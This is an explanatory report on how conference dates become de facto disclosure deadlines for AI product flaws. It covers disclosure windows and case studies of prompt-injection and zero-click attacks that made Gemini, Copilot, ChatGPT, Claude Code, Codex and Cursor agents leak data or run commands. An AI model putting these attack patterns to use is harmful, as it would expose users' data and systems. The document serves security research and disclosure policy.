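# Conference Talks and Paper Deadlines as Disclosure Deadlines for AI Security Flaws

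## How a security flaw goes from discovery to publication

By custom, someone who finds a security flaw in an AI product, as in any other software, first tells the vendor (the company that makes or runs the product) and later tells the public, including the product's users. The public often learns of the flaw at a conference, through a talk at a hacker event such as Black Hat or DEF CON or a paper at an academic meeting. In those cases, the vendor has until the event to repair the flaw.

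Security researchers call this custom coordinated disclosure. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define it as a process in which the public learns of a vulnerability only after the vendor has received a report and had "sufficient time" to deal with it. Disclosure is delayed because announcing a flaw without a remedy helps attackers until the remedy arrives. The definition doesn't specify how much time is sufficient, and much of the argument about disclosure concerns that question.

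### One flaw, step by step

Suppose a researcher discovers that an AI email assistant obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an incoming message. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process that follows, coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), into phases, starting with the report. The researcher writes down what happens and how to reproduce it, and sends this privately to the vendor or, if the vendor does not answer, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which relays flaw reports between researchers and vendors. Deadlines usually count from the day of the report rather than the day of the discovery, so a researcher can hold a finding for months before the vendor's deadline starts to run.

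The vendor then triages the report, working out whether it is right and how urgent it is. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and then rank the flaw by risk. Reports can stall at this stage because they lack the detail needed to reproduce the problem or describe a flaw the vendor already knows about. Even valid reports have to wait, since no development team can take up everything on the day it arrives.

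The fix may be a patch, a changed setting or some other control that blocks the attack. CISA recommends that the vendor let the researcher check the fix, search the product for other flaws of the same class, and release the fix within the time promised in the vendor's own policy, even if that falls outside the normal release cycle. The vendor then publishes an advisory, and the researcher publishes a write-up or gives a talk. The flaw may also get an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the aim is for the vendor, reporter and agency to publish simultaneously. Users of installed software still have to apply the update, and until they do, their machines remain vulnerable to the published flaw.

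The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication. During it, the parties often keep quiet under an embargo, which CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines as an informal agreement among the people working on a case to publish nothing until some future time. An embargo needs an exact end date and time. It should last between a few days and a few months, and must not be extended repeatedly into an indefinite delay. It is not a contract, so anyone may refuse it or leave, and the main consequence is that the others may be less willing to cooperate next time. A bug bounty, a vendor's payment for reported flaws, often has stricter terms, since a finder who talks early can lose the payment or, in some programmes, the vendor's promise not to take legal action. When an embargo ends, the parties may publish but don't have to. Academic venues also use "embargo" to mean a setting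 that keeps an accepted paper offline until a stated date.

An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone else may find the same flaw a week later, which security researchers call rediscovery, and that person is free to publish or exploit it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* therefore treats every agreed date as dependent on what people outside the agreement do. The CISA guide adds that, for the same reason, a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk.

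### The 45-day and 90-day windows

The older of the two deadlines used as reference points in this field is CERT/CC's 45 days. CERT/CC (2000) announced on a security mailing list that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it. The rule has hardly changed since. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC still publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch or workaround ready.

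The 45-day default is a compromise. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also thinks that announcing flaws unnecessarily, when there is no evidence of exploitation, may not serve public safety. But it argues against waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, people who find flaws and have no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act. Active exploitation shortens the 45 days, and a fix that requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system lengthens them. CERT/CC also negotiates other dates with vendors when necessary.

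The 90-day window comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies. Since 13 November 2026, its rule has been that "vulnerabilities will be disclosed 90 days after they are reported to the vendor" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*), whether or not a fix exists. Previously, vendors that fixed a flaw in time got a further 30 days before the details came out, so that users could install the patch. The few remaining exceptions cover flaws that attackers are exploiting, flaws that others have made public, requests from the vendor to publish, and rare cases such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

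Project Zero (2019) explains the reason for its fixed deadline in an FAQ last updated in July 2025. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted under the deadline from February 2015 onward, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a fix. These are the team's own figures, and there is no matched group of reports without a deadline to compare them with. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no set date, so part of the improvement may come from that priority.

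Project Zero will cut its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 because of AI. Silvanovich argues that secrecy now protects users less because language models help attackers find flaws faster, make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw, and let attackers work out an attack from a released patch almost immediately. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reasons in much the same way about the flaws it finds in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Project Zero applies the same deadline regardless of severity, on the ground that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw.

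These cuts are in tension with CERT/CC's doubt about anything below 45 days, which is based on how fast a large vendor can work. Project Zero and Anthropic reason mainly from how long a flaw is likely to stay secret. If both arguments are right, a 30-day window will make more flaws public before they are fixed. Vendors raised this concern when Project Zero consulted them, so Project Zero is shortening its window in steps. Announced windows can also slip. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

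### Talks and papers

Black Hat is a series of security conferences that began in 1997. Its best-known event takes place in Las Vegas every August. Black Hat announced over 100 research talks, which it calls Briefings, for 5 and 6 August 2026 (Black Hat, 2026). DEF CON follows in the same city, and in 2026 it ran from 7 to 9 August. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called DEF CON the world's largest annual hacker convention (EFF, 2026).

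Academic security researchers have their own conferences. The top four are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). In computer science, such conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. They publish the papers they accept, and the accompanying talks are secondary.

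Black Hat, by contrast, selects speakers on the basis of a proposal. For its December 2026 event in London, Black Hat (2026) asks for an abstract of 75 to 300 words, a detailed outline and an account of what is new in the research; a white paper is optional. MEACS, one of the communities that run their own programmes inside DEF CON, similarly asks in its *Call for Speakers* for an abstract of at most 250 words and an outline or research summary. Black Hat describes its Briefings as peer-reviewed, and a review board evaluates every proposal, but the material it reviews is mostly a plan for a talk.

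Reviewers at an academic conference read the whole paper, including the method and the measurements, and can reject it if an experiment does not support its claim. Authors commonly respond in a rebuttal before the decision. If the venue accepts the paper, they submit a final version, called the camera-ready. Several strangers have therefore read the full paper well before the venue publishes it. A conference speaker, by contrast, can keep changing the slides and talking to the vendor until shortly before the talk.

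### What can go wrong in an AI product

The email assistant described earlier is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction to forward the user's other mail. A jailbreak, which usually comes from the user, is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A user might, for instance, present a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel.

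Extraction attacks obtain information from a model that the vendor did not mean to release. A chatbot may repeat a private person's phone number from its training text, or an outsider may send a model enough queries to calculate some of its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A cruder attack related to the second uses the model's answers to build an imitation of it. Cattell and colleagues discuss an early CVE entry for this kind of attack, filed in 2019 about a system made by the security company Proofpoint.

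AI tools also have ordinary software bugs, such as a website that fails to check who has logged in and shows one customer's chats to another. The code libraries developers use to build models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, have CVE entries like any other software. The categories sometimes overlap. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 entry for an attack through a language model that let the attacker run code on someone else's computer.

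Many of these products are hosted, which means that they run on the vendor's computers and reach the user through a website or another program. The vendor can change a hosted product centrally, and no user has to install anything. In the vocabulary of the CERT/CC guide, the company is then both vendor and deployer. The phase in which an update spreads slowly across many machines all but disappears, and with it the case for holding back details while users patch. (Models and tools that people download and run themselves get no such benefit.)

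Finding a fix can take longer for a model than for conventional software. Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model may mean retraining it or changing its architecture, while a conventional bug tends to have a clear remedy. They add that users cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and that the problem is no longer reproducible after a repair. An outsider may therefore find it hard to tell whether or when a flaw was fixed.

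The 45-day and 90-day windows are the policies of particular organisations, and a graduate student or independent researcher who finds a flaw in a chatbot may follow neither. CERT/CC's only general answer to how long is long enough is "It depends." This leaves open who sets the date when no fixed window applies.

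## How a conference talk becomes a deadline

Once a conference schedules a researcher's talk about a flaw, the date of the talk becomes a de facto disclosure deadline. The organisers chose the date for reasons unrelated to the flaw, but it works as a deadline because the flaw will become public that day whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The date is not a deadline if the vendor has already fixed and announced the flaw, or if the speaker is willing to leave the flaw out of the talk when the fix is late.

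Other dates in a disclosure are set differently. A policy deadline, such as Project Zero's 90 days, runs from the date of the private report. A contractual embargo, such as one a bug bounty may impose, lasts for the period set in the contract. A vendor's patch date is the day the vendor plans to release its fix, and the vendor can change that date.

When a researcher plans to present a flaw at a conference, the vendor has only the time between the report and the talk. Neither of them chooses the conference date, and it doesn't depend on when the flaw is reported. If the talk is on 9 December, the vendor has 140 days after a report on 22 July but only seven after a report on 2 December. When several kinds of date apply to one flaw, the vendor has to work to whichever brings publication first.

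### Why speakers keep to the date

Large conferences fix their dates long before most speakers have anything to present. DEF CON announced the dates of its August 2027 event in October 2025, according to the news posts collected with its *Call for Hosts* (2026). Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021) required speakers to be ready to present at any time during the conference, but had no provision for moving a talk to a later conference. Withdrawing can also mean a long wait. The call for Black Hat's December 2026 event in London closed two weeks before that year's Las Vegas talks, so a speaker who pulled out of Las Vegas in August to give a vendor more time had already missed it.

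Speakers have more control over the content. DEF CON (2011) told accepted speakers that they could change a talk until the last minute, as long as they did not deviate from what the organisers had accepted. A speaker could therefore cut a detail that would help attackers, but cutting the flaw itself would often make it a different talk from the one accepted.

Researchers hold flaws back for conference talks because organisers want new material. In 2021 Black Hat gave priority to submissions with new research, tools or vulnerabilities. Black Hat's *Slides & CPEs* advertises "zero-day exploits", which are attacks on flaws that the vendor has had no time to fix, for the April 2026 event in Singapore. Shostack, who sits on the review board, writes in *Blackhat and Human Factors* (2026) that the board prefers fully original work but will consider a new talk designed for the Black Hat audience.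 SecTor, a Toronto conference that takes submissions through Black Hat's system, has a similar preference, but its *Call for Papers* (2025) doesn't automatically disqualify research that its authors have presented before. Publishing early therefore lowers a researcher's chances of being accepted but doesn't rule the talk out.

The same preference can delay publication. If a vendor repairs a hosted chatbot within a week of the report, a researcher who has applied to speak in December still has a reason to keep quiet until then. The delay probably does users little harm if the fix works, but customers who want to know whether the flaw exposed their data have to wait.

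Speakers and their employers also gain from the attention. In its advice to applicants, Black Hat lists getting a "next / dream job" among the reasons to submit. The form for the London event has an optional field for a public-relations representative who wants copies of the correspondence, and Black Hat puts the speaker's employer on its website unless an independent researcher opts out. DEF CON opened press registration for its August 2026 event in February. An employer that has planned publicity around a talk has a reason to keep to the date, although this doesn't show how often employers press speakers to do so.

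### What the organisers ask about a flaw

Black Hat's preparation document for the London form lists a compulsory "New Vulnerabilities" field. Applicants must state whether the research discloses a new flaw and, if it does, describe the technical details, the affected systems and the potential impact. The reviewers therefore receive an account of the flaw on the day of submission, and can learn of it before the vendor does if the researcher has not yet reported it. Black Hat's review boards had nearly 70 members in 2021, and they read submissions under a non-disclosure agreement.

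In the "Disclosure Status" field of Black Hat's form, applicants with a vulnerability talk state whether they have disclosed the flaw. Those who answer yes give the vendor notifications, the dates, the current status and whether a patch is available. Black Hat says it "strongly supports coordinated disclosure", but the field lacks the asterisk that marks compulsory fields, and the form doesn't ask applicants who answer no for an explanation or plan. SecTor's 2025 form was more demanding. It asked whether the applicant had told the affected vendor, and asked for an account of the vendor's response, the timeline and the state of the patch.

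Black Hat requires applicants to complete "Plans to Publish Elsewhere", which covers the period before the event. Applicants list planned conference talks, blogs and social media posts, say how much each will disclose, and must tell Black Hat if the plans change after the call closes. Black Hat does not forbid earlier publication, but a researcher who agrees with a vendor to publish in October has to report that plan to the organisers, who want research their audience hasn't seen.

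The preparation document does not require speakers to notify the vendor, and neither did the 2021 terms. Black Hat wrote in those terms that it "strongly supports and encourages" coordinated disclosure, but the conditions that speakers accepted covered matters such as recording, plagiarism, sales pitches and conduct. SecTor's speaker terms don't require notification either. Both organisers reserve the right to rescind an acceptance without giving a reason, so they could drop a talk whose speaker had not notified the vendor, but they don't commit to doing so.

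In 2021, Black Hat described a partnership with the Electronic Frontier Foundation that gave researchers free advice on the legality of their planned talks. EFF lawyers offered help with upcoming talks again at the 2026 Las Vegas event. This helps speakers who fear legal trouble, but it doesn't ensure that the vendor hears about the flaw in time.

DEF CON's wording has sometimes been firmer. Its 2011 call gave preference to several kinds of material, including zero-day attacks "with responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. The review board for the 2018 event had 16 general reviewers and six subject specialists, according to *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board* (Highwiz, 2018). Highwiz, one of the reviewers, describes colleagues looking up earlier disclosures on a topic and a member called Jericho advising the board on disclosure questions, but mentions no rule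 that a speaker must have contacted the vendor.

For its programme at DEF CON 34 in 2026, MEACS set a rule that vulnerability research "must follow responsible disclosure". It also told applicants not to submit material under a non-disclosure agreement or embargo that they could not clear before the event. A researcher whose embargo ran past the event therefore had to persuade the vendor to shorten it or stay out of the programme. The rule applies only to MEACS speakers, and "responsible disclosure" does not by itself specify how many days the vendor should get.

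### The calendars and the usual windows

Black Hat's call for Las Vegas closed on 20 March 2026 (Moore, 2026, *Red Canary CFP tracker*). Black Hat (2026) announced the line-up on 2 June, and the talks began on 5 August. DEF CON 34 opened the next day. It had no single submission deadline because its villages and communities issue their own calls. Its main call for papers was open by 5 February. AppSec Village's *Call for Proposals* (2026), on application security, closed on 31 May, and MEACS accepted proposals until 22 July. The table also includes DEF CON's main call from 2011 for historical comparison.

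| Call | Closing date | Decisions | Event or talks begin | Days from closing | Days from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat Europe 2026 | 22 July | by 25 September | 9 December | 140 | 75 |
| Black Hat USA 2026 | 20 March | line-up announced 2 June | 5 August | 138 | 64 |
| AppSec Village, DEF CON 34 | 31 May | – | 6 August | 67 | – |
| MEACS, DEF CON 34 | 22 July | by 27 July | 6 August | 15 | 10 |
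| DEF CON main call, 2011 | 27 May | by 10 June | 4 August | 69 | 55 |

The London call closed on 22 July, 140 days before the first talks. A researcher who told the vendor that day would have given it more time than either of the usual disclosure windows, CERT/CC's 45 days or Project Zero's 90. Some researchers may prefer to wait until they know they have a slot. A report on 25 September, when decisions were due, would still have left the vendor 75 days, 30 more than CERT/CC's window but 15 fewer than Project Zero's. To give the full 90 days, the researcher had to report by 10 September, two weeks before the decisions. For Las Vegas, the corresponding date was 7 May, almost four weeks before Black Hat announced the line-up.

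The MEACS calendar is much tighter. If a speaker reported a flaw only on the closing date, the vendor had 15 days. To give the vendor 45 days before DEF CON opened, the speaker had to report the flaw by 22 June, the day the MEACS call opened. Researchers can report a flaw months before they look for a place to present it, so a short interval between call and event doesn't necessarily mean a short disclosure window. But MEACS applicants who had not yet contacted the vendor had very little time left to do so.

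Black Hat sets no minimum notice for vendors in its preparation document, and it set none in its 2021 terms. A vendor gets 140 days only if the researcher reports the flaw on the earlier of the two dates, and 75 if the researcher reports on London's decision date. Even 75 days is more than twice the 30-day windows that Anthropic and Project Zero plan, but a speaker who waits until December can leave the vendor a few days.

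### What an abstract can give away

Part of the finding may become public well before the talk. Black Hat asks applicants to its London event, under "Publication Timing", whether it may publish an accepted submission immediately. If they agree, Black Hat can post the title, abstract, audience takeaways and speaker details from 1 August, which is 130 days before the talks and only ten days after the call for submissions closed. If a speaker refuses, Black Hat contacts them before publishing anything.

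An abstract can help an attacker even if it contains no technical instructions. Suppose a speaker writes in one that a shared document can make a named AI assistant send a user's files to a stranger. Readers then know which product to test, where to put the hidden instructions and what those instructions can achieve. An attacker still doesn't know the exact wording but can try many versions. Such a hint is more valuable if, as Silvanovich argues, language models help people find flaws faster.

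Sometimes a talk's title reveals enough for others to start looking for the flaw. The DEF CON 34 schedule of the AI Village, a group concerned with AI security, included a session on "Zero-Click Backdoors in OpenClaw". The title names the product and the class of flaw, one that an attacker can exploit without the victim doing anything. It does not show whether the developers had already fixed the problem, in which case naming it did much less harm.

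A vendor's effective deadline for a fix may be the day the abstract appears. For the Las Vegas conference, a vendor that heard about a flaw on the closing date for submissions had 138 days until the talks but only 74 until Black Hat announced the line-up. Speakers can reduce the risk by refusing early publication of the abstract or leaving out the product's name. However, omitting the name is hard to reconcile with Black Hat's instructions, which call for a title that tells practitioners "exactly what they're getting" and an abstract that includes the findings.

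Publishing the research elsewhere can also make the deadline earlier. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Papers* invites people planning Black Hat or DEF CON talks to submit academic papers too. Shostack notes that academic programme committees often do not count a Black Hat talk as prior publication. A flaw may then have two publication dates, and the vendor has to be ready by the earlier one.

### When the public can see the talk

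People in the room learn of the flaw during the talk, and others may be able to read the slides soon afterwards. For the Singapore event, Black Hat promised to post presentation materials online by 8 a.m. the next day if the speaker supplied them. Recordings take much longer. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) covers 2,295 talks from 2025 and 2026 at Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller security conference in Las Vegas the same week. Black Hat filmed 101 of its 110 Briefings in 2025 and took seven months to put the recordings on YouTube, although pass holders could watch them earlier. BSidesLV filmed 121 of 124 eligible talks and released them together after four months.

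The fastest group of DEF CON recordings came out after a median delay of 61 days, and about two thirds of the programme never became available. Over all three events, 54% of the programme went unrecorded. A vendor can't treat a missing recording as extra time, because attackers may have been in the audience or read the slides. Users who didn't attend can be worse informed than those attackers, particularly if neither the speaker nor the vendor publishes a written account.

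Semgrep also found that the share of talks with an AI theme rose by ten percentage points between the two years. It counted 105 talks at the 2025 DEF CON with AI as a primary theme, or 11% by its calculation. The number of talks that combined AI with attack language rose from 23 to 47 across the three events, while the number that combined it with defence language fell from 19 to 17. These figures include talks about using AI to find flaws in other software, so they don't show how many speakers disclosed flaws in AI products.

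Semgrep sells tools that find flaws in code, sponsored all three events and had employees speaking at them. Its write-up promotes its own approach to AI security. These interests could bias its interpretation of the trends more than its recording figures, which are simple counts. Semgrep applied the same 27 topic categories in both years, which makes the rise in AI talks more credible, but for 2026 it relied mainly on titles and abstracts.

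### Pwn2Own starts the vendor's clock

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers win money by breaking into widely used products with flaws they have found. It has had an AI category since 2025. The 2026 contest ran from 14 to 16 May at OffensiveCon, a security conference in Berlin, and contestants attempted ten of the 13 AI targets on offer. The targets included the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex, as well as Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, describes the process in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

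At Pwn2Own, contestants demonstrate an attack and must hand over a white paper explaining it. The organisers then take the flaw through a disclosure process and withhold the details until the disclosure period ends. The vendor's time to produce a fix begins with the event, whereas at Black Hat it can end on the event date. The public learns immediately from the results which products the contestants broke into. Trend Micro also described the general weaknesses behind the attacks on the coding assistants while the details remained secret.

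This arrangement removes the risk that a speaker reports a flaw only days before explaining it on stage. It can still delay the report, because if a contestant tells the vendor early, the vendor may fix the flaw before the contest. Trend Micro notes that frequent updates already make Ollama a hard target, since an attack that took weeks to develop may fail on the latest version.

Teams rediscovered flaws even within the contest. Four teams attacked Claude Code, and in two cases the organisers ruled that the flaws matched ones already found in the same competition. One team found two flaws in Ollama, one of which was already known but still unpatched.

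## AI product flaws whose publication date was a talk

Many AI flaws have become public at Black Hat, but the talk didn't necessarily set the date. The researchers might have published that week anyway, or they might have disclosed most of their findings months earlier. A few cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough known dates, or nearly enough, to tell these possibilities apart.

### A test for whether the talk set the date

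A talk set the publication date if the details would otherwise have come out on a different day. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to be indirect. One sign is that the researchers withheld the details until the talk even though the vendor had already fixed the flaw. The usual reason for secrecy is to protect users until there is a fix, so something else must explain the wait. Another sign is a fix released shortly before the talk, say within two weeks, which suggests that the vendor was working towards that date. The best evidence would be a statement from the researchers that they waited for the conference, but none of the verdicts below rests on one.

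A talk can determine when the public learns of a flaw without affecting the vendor. If researchers withhold details until the talk even though the flaw is already fixed, that is evidence only about the timing of publication. Showing that the conference was also a deadline for the repair requires evidence that the fix came shortly before the talk.

Either sign can mislead. Researchers sometimes keep quiet after a first fix because the vendor is still strengthening the product, and a vendor may release a fix in early August because its next version was due then.

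### The calendar invitation that hijacked Gemini

At Black Hat in August 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach showed that instructions hidden in a Google Calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant act for an attacker. Witts (2025) reported the demonstration on 7 August in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*. On their page about the research, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list consequences ranging from spam to stolen emails and opened windows in the victim's home.

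Google had known for about half a year. The researchers told it in February, according to Tom's Hardware. In June, Google published a blog post on the layers of protection it was using against prompt injection. It isn't clear when between February and June Google introduced those protections.

The academic paper on the attack gives a firmer latest date for Google's mitigations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) rates 73% of the threats analysed as a high or critical risk to users, then reassesses them with Google's mitigations and puts the remaining risk between very low and medium. The paper was submitted on 16 August, nine days after Witts's report, so the mitigations must have been in place by then. Google had probably introduced them some time earlier, since the reassessment would have taken work.

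The case passes the test whichever way the uncertain dates are resolved. If the protections were working by the time of the June post, the researchers withheld the details for at least five more weeks, and the conference is the best explanation for the delay. If Google finished the protections only shortly before the talk, the conference may also have determined when Google made the repair. This conclusion would be wrong if Google and the researchers had agreed on a six-month embargo that happened to end in August, which would have produced the same dates.

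### Zenity and the flaws of several vendors at once

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented ways of turning Microsoft's Copilot against the organisations that use it at Black Hat in 2024. Ynetnews' *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* describes the company's 2025 talk as building on that earlier "revelation". The test can't be applied to the 2024 work without the dates when Zenity told Microsoft and when Microsoft made its repairs. All that can be said without them is that the public heard about the work at the talk.

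Zenity (2025) announced on 6 August that its co-founder Michael Bargury and researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat had presented the 2025 findings, called AgentFlayer, at Black Hat. The attacks let an outsider take control of an AI agent, or get data out of it, without any action by the user. They worked on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and the coding tool Cursor, among others. The following week, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn* (2025) reported that Google was also among the affected companies.

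According to OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), OpenAI mitigated the ChatGPT flaw "after disclosure". That could mean after Zenity's private report or after the talk, in which case users were still exposed on 6 August. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to generate these summaries, so the exact wording may not mean much.

The shared date is better evidence. OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and the maker of Cursor have separate engineers and release schedules, so they are very unlikely to have all finished on the same day. Zenity must have chosen the date, and the talk is the obvious reason. Zenity may have grouped the findings for effect and then looked for the best week to release them, but even then the conference determined when the public learned of them. This doesn't show that any of the vendors hurried.

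Zenity again presented findings at Black Hat in 2026. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) covers this work, which concerns browsers with built-in AI agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Flaws in five vendors' products again became public at one event, which suggests that the talk set the publication date, but not that it determined when the vendors fixed the flaws.

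### Novee's findings came out in instalments

Novee Security, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Gemini CLI from Google and Codex from OpenAI. Developers can let these agents run unattended on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they sort bug reports and review proposed changes. Elad Meged of Novee found that an outsider could post material there that made an agent run commands or reveal a project's secret keys. Meged presented the work on 5 August 2026, the first day of that year's Briefings, but much of it was already public.

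GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory on Gemini CLI to 24 April. The fix changed how the tool decides which folders to trust, and Google warned that this could break existing set-ups. The Hacker News (2026) reported that users had to review their automated workflows and choose one of two new configurations, so Google could hardly have released the change quietly. Novee gave its own explanation at about the same time. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, quotes Novee's researchers on how the tool had loaded a folder's settings without anyone reviewing them.

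Anthropic's case came two months later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 23 June as the date of the CVE entry for one of the Claude Code flaws and describes the mechanism in some detail. In its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanked Novee and said that users with automatic updates already had the fix.

Both flaws were made public before the Black Hat talk, which came 103 days after Google's advisory and 43 days after the CVE entry. But Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports a first round of disclosure in late July and says that the full attack chains first appeared at Black Hat. Meged had found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub tool, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Users who read the June advisory learned about the last of the three,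 which Anthropic rated as moderate, at 6.0 out of 10, but would have had trouble guessing that two others had preceded it.

The talk and the publicity just before it were probably the first public notice of other parts of the work. 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 "설계대로" 해명*, says that neither the first of the Claude Code flaws nor the problem in Codex has a CVE entry or an announced fixed version, but Witts writes that the vendors have patched everything. Both can be true if the vendors closed these routes by changing how their automated workflows run. Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, and OpenAI split a two-stage process into separate jobs.

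According to 송, OpenAI told Novee that the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex runs, had behaved exactly as documented. The company still changed the workflow and added a warning to its guidance. But a vendor that doesn't consider a finding a flaw has little reason to issue an advisory or request a CVE entry. Users may then learn of the problem only when the researcher gives a talk, and in such cases the conference influences the disclosure date more than it did for Gemini CLI.

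The abstract may also have hinted at the flaw early. Black Hat announced its line-up on 2 June, three weeks before the CVE entry for Claude Code appeared. In a guide to the event, Straiker, another AI security company, summarised Meged's session as an attack on agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that run unattended in official workflows. The summary identifies the vendors and the kind of failure but no individual flaw. If Black Hat published the abstract with the line-up, attackers knew roughly where to look in Anthropic's agent during those three weeks, while users had no CVE entry to consult.

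Novee had commercial reasons to save material for August, since a young company selling security tests benefits from press attention. *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* (Mitchell, 2026), published on 31 July, previewed four sessions by the company at Black Hat and DEF CON. It also included Novee's statement that it had raised $51.5 million within four months of its founding. Novee released the serious, already fixed flaws early and presented the complete story on stage, which let it get this attention while still informing users about the two flaws with advisories.

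### Similar flaws that came out without a talk

EchoLeak mostly resembles the Gemini case but ended differently. Researchers at Aim Security found that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's internal data without anyone clicking anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, a month before Google heard about the calendar invitations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 11 June that Aim had gone public only after Microsoft had dealt with the problem. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, said customers didn't need to take any action and thanked the researchers.

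The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the repair took about five months. Aim delayed publication until it was complete, so Microsoft's progress set the date. Aim would have had to stay silent for another eight weeks after the fix to present EchoLeak as new at Black Hat, but it published instead.

The test works less well on a Claude Code case from 2026. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a flaw in the same GitHub tool that Meged later attacked. The Hacker News (2026) dates the report to January and says that Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, then made further improvements through the spring. RyotaK published the details in June, two months before Black Hat. Had they come out at the conference instead, the months of silence after a four-day fix would have looked like clear evidence that the talk set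 the date. But Anthropic's continuing work on the tool is enough to explain the silence. A long wait after a first fix is therefore weak evidence that a talk set the date, unless the vendor had finished its work on the flaw.

GMO Flatt Security, Novee and Microsoft all found serious problems in the Claude Code GitHub tool within months of each other. Microsoft (2026) reported on 5 June that the tool could expose secret keys when the agent read untrusted content. Kovacs mentions another team that had hijacked related agents from several vendors through comments on GitHub. These were not all the same flaw, so they don't strictly count as rediscovery, but they suggest that a researcher who holds such a finding for an August talk can't assume that nobody else has it.

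Vendors of hosted products can sometimes act much faster than Microsoft did over EchoLeak. AgentForger, a flaw in ChatGPT, let an attacker create an agent with an employee's access to company systems. SecurityWeek writes that Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed it on 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, any organisation that had connected its business applications to ChatGPT's workspace agents was exposed until then.

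The table compares the cases. The interval is given as a range when only the month of a report is known, and a dash marks a date without a firm source.

| Case | Private report | Fix or advisory | Talk | Days between | Did the talk set the date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, Zenity | – | – | August 2024 | – | Can't tell |
| AgentFlayer, Zenity | – | – | 6 August 2025 | – | Probably, for publication |
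| Gemini calendar invitation | February 2025 | by 16 August 2025 | by 7 August 2025 | 160–187, report to talk | Probably |
| Gemini CLI, Novee | – | 24 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 103, advisory to talk | Only for the full attack |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316), Novee | – | by 23 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 43, CVE entry to talk | Only for the full attack |
| Codex, Novee | – | workflow change, no numbered version | 5 August 2026 | – | Probably, to within two weeks |
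| EchoLeak, Aim Security | January 2025 | by 11 June 2025 | none | 131–161, report to publication | No |
| Claude Code GitHub tool, GMO Flatt Security | January 2026 | core fix within four days | none known | 121–180, report to publication | No |
| AgentForger, Zenity | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | – | 4, report to fix | Can't tell |

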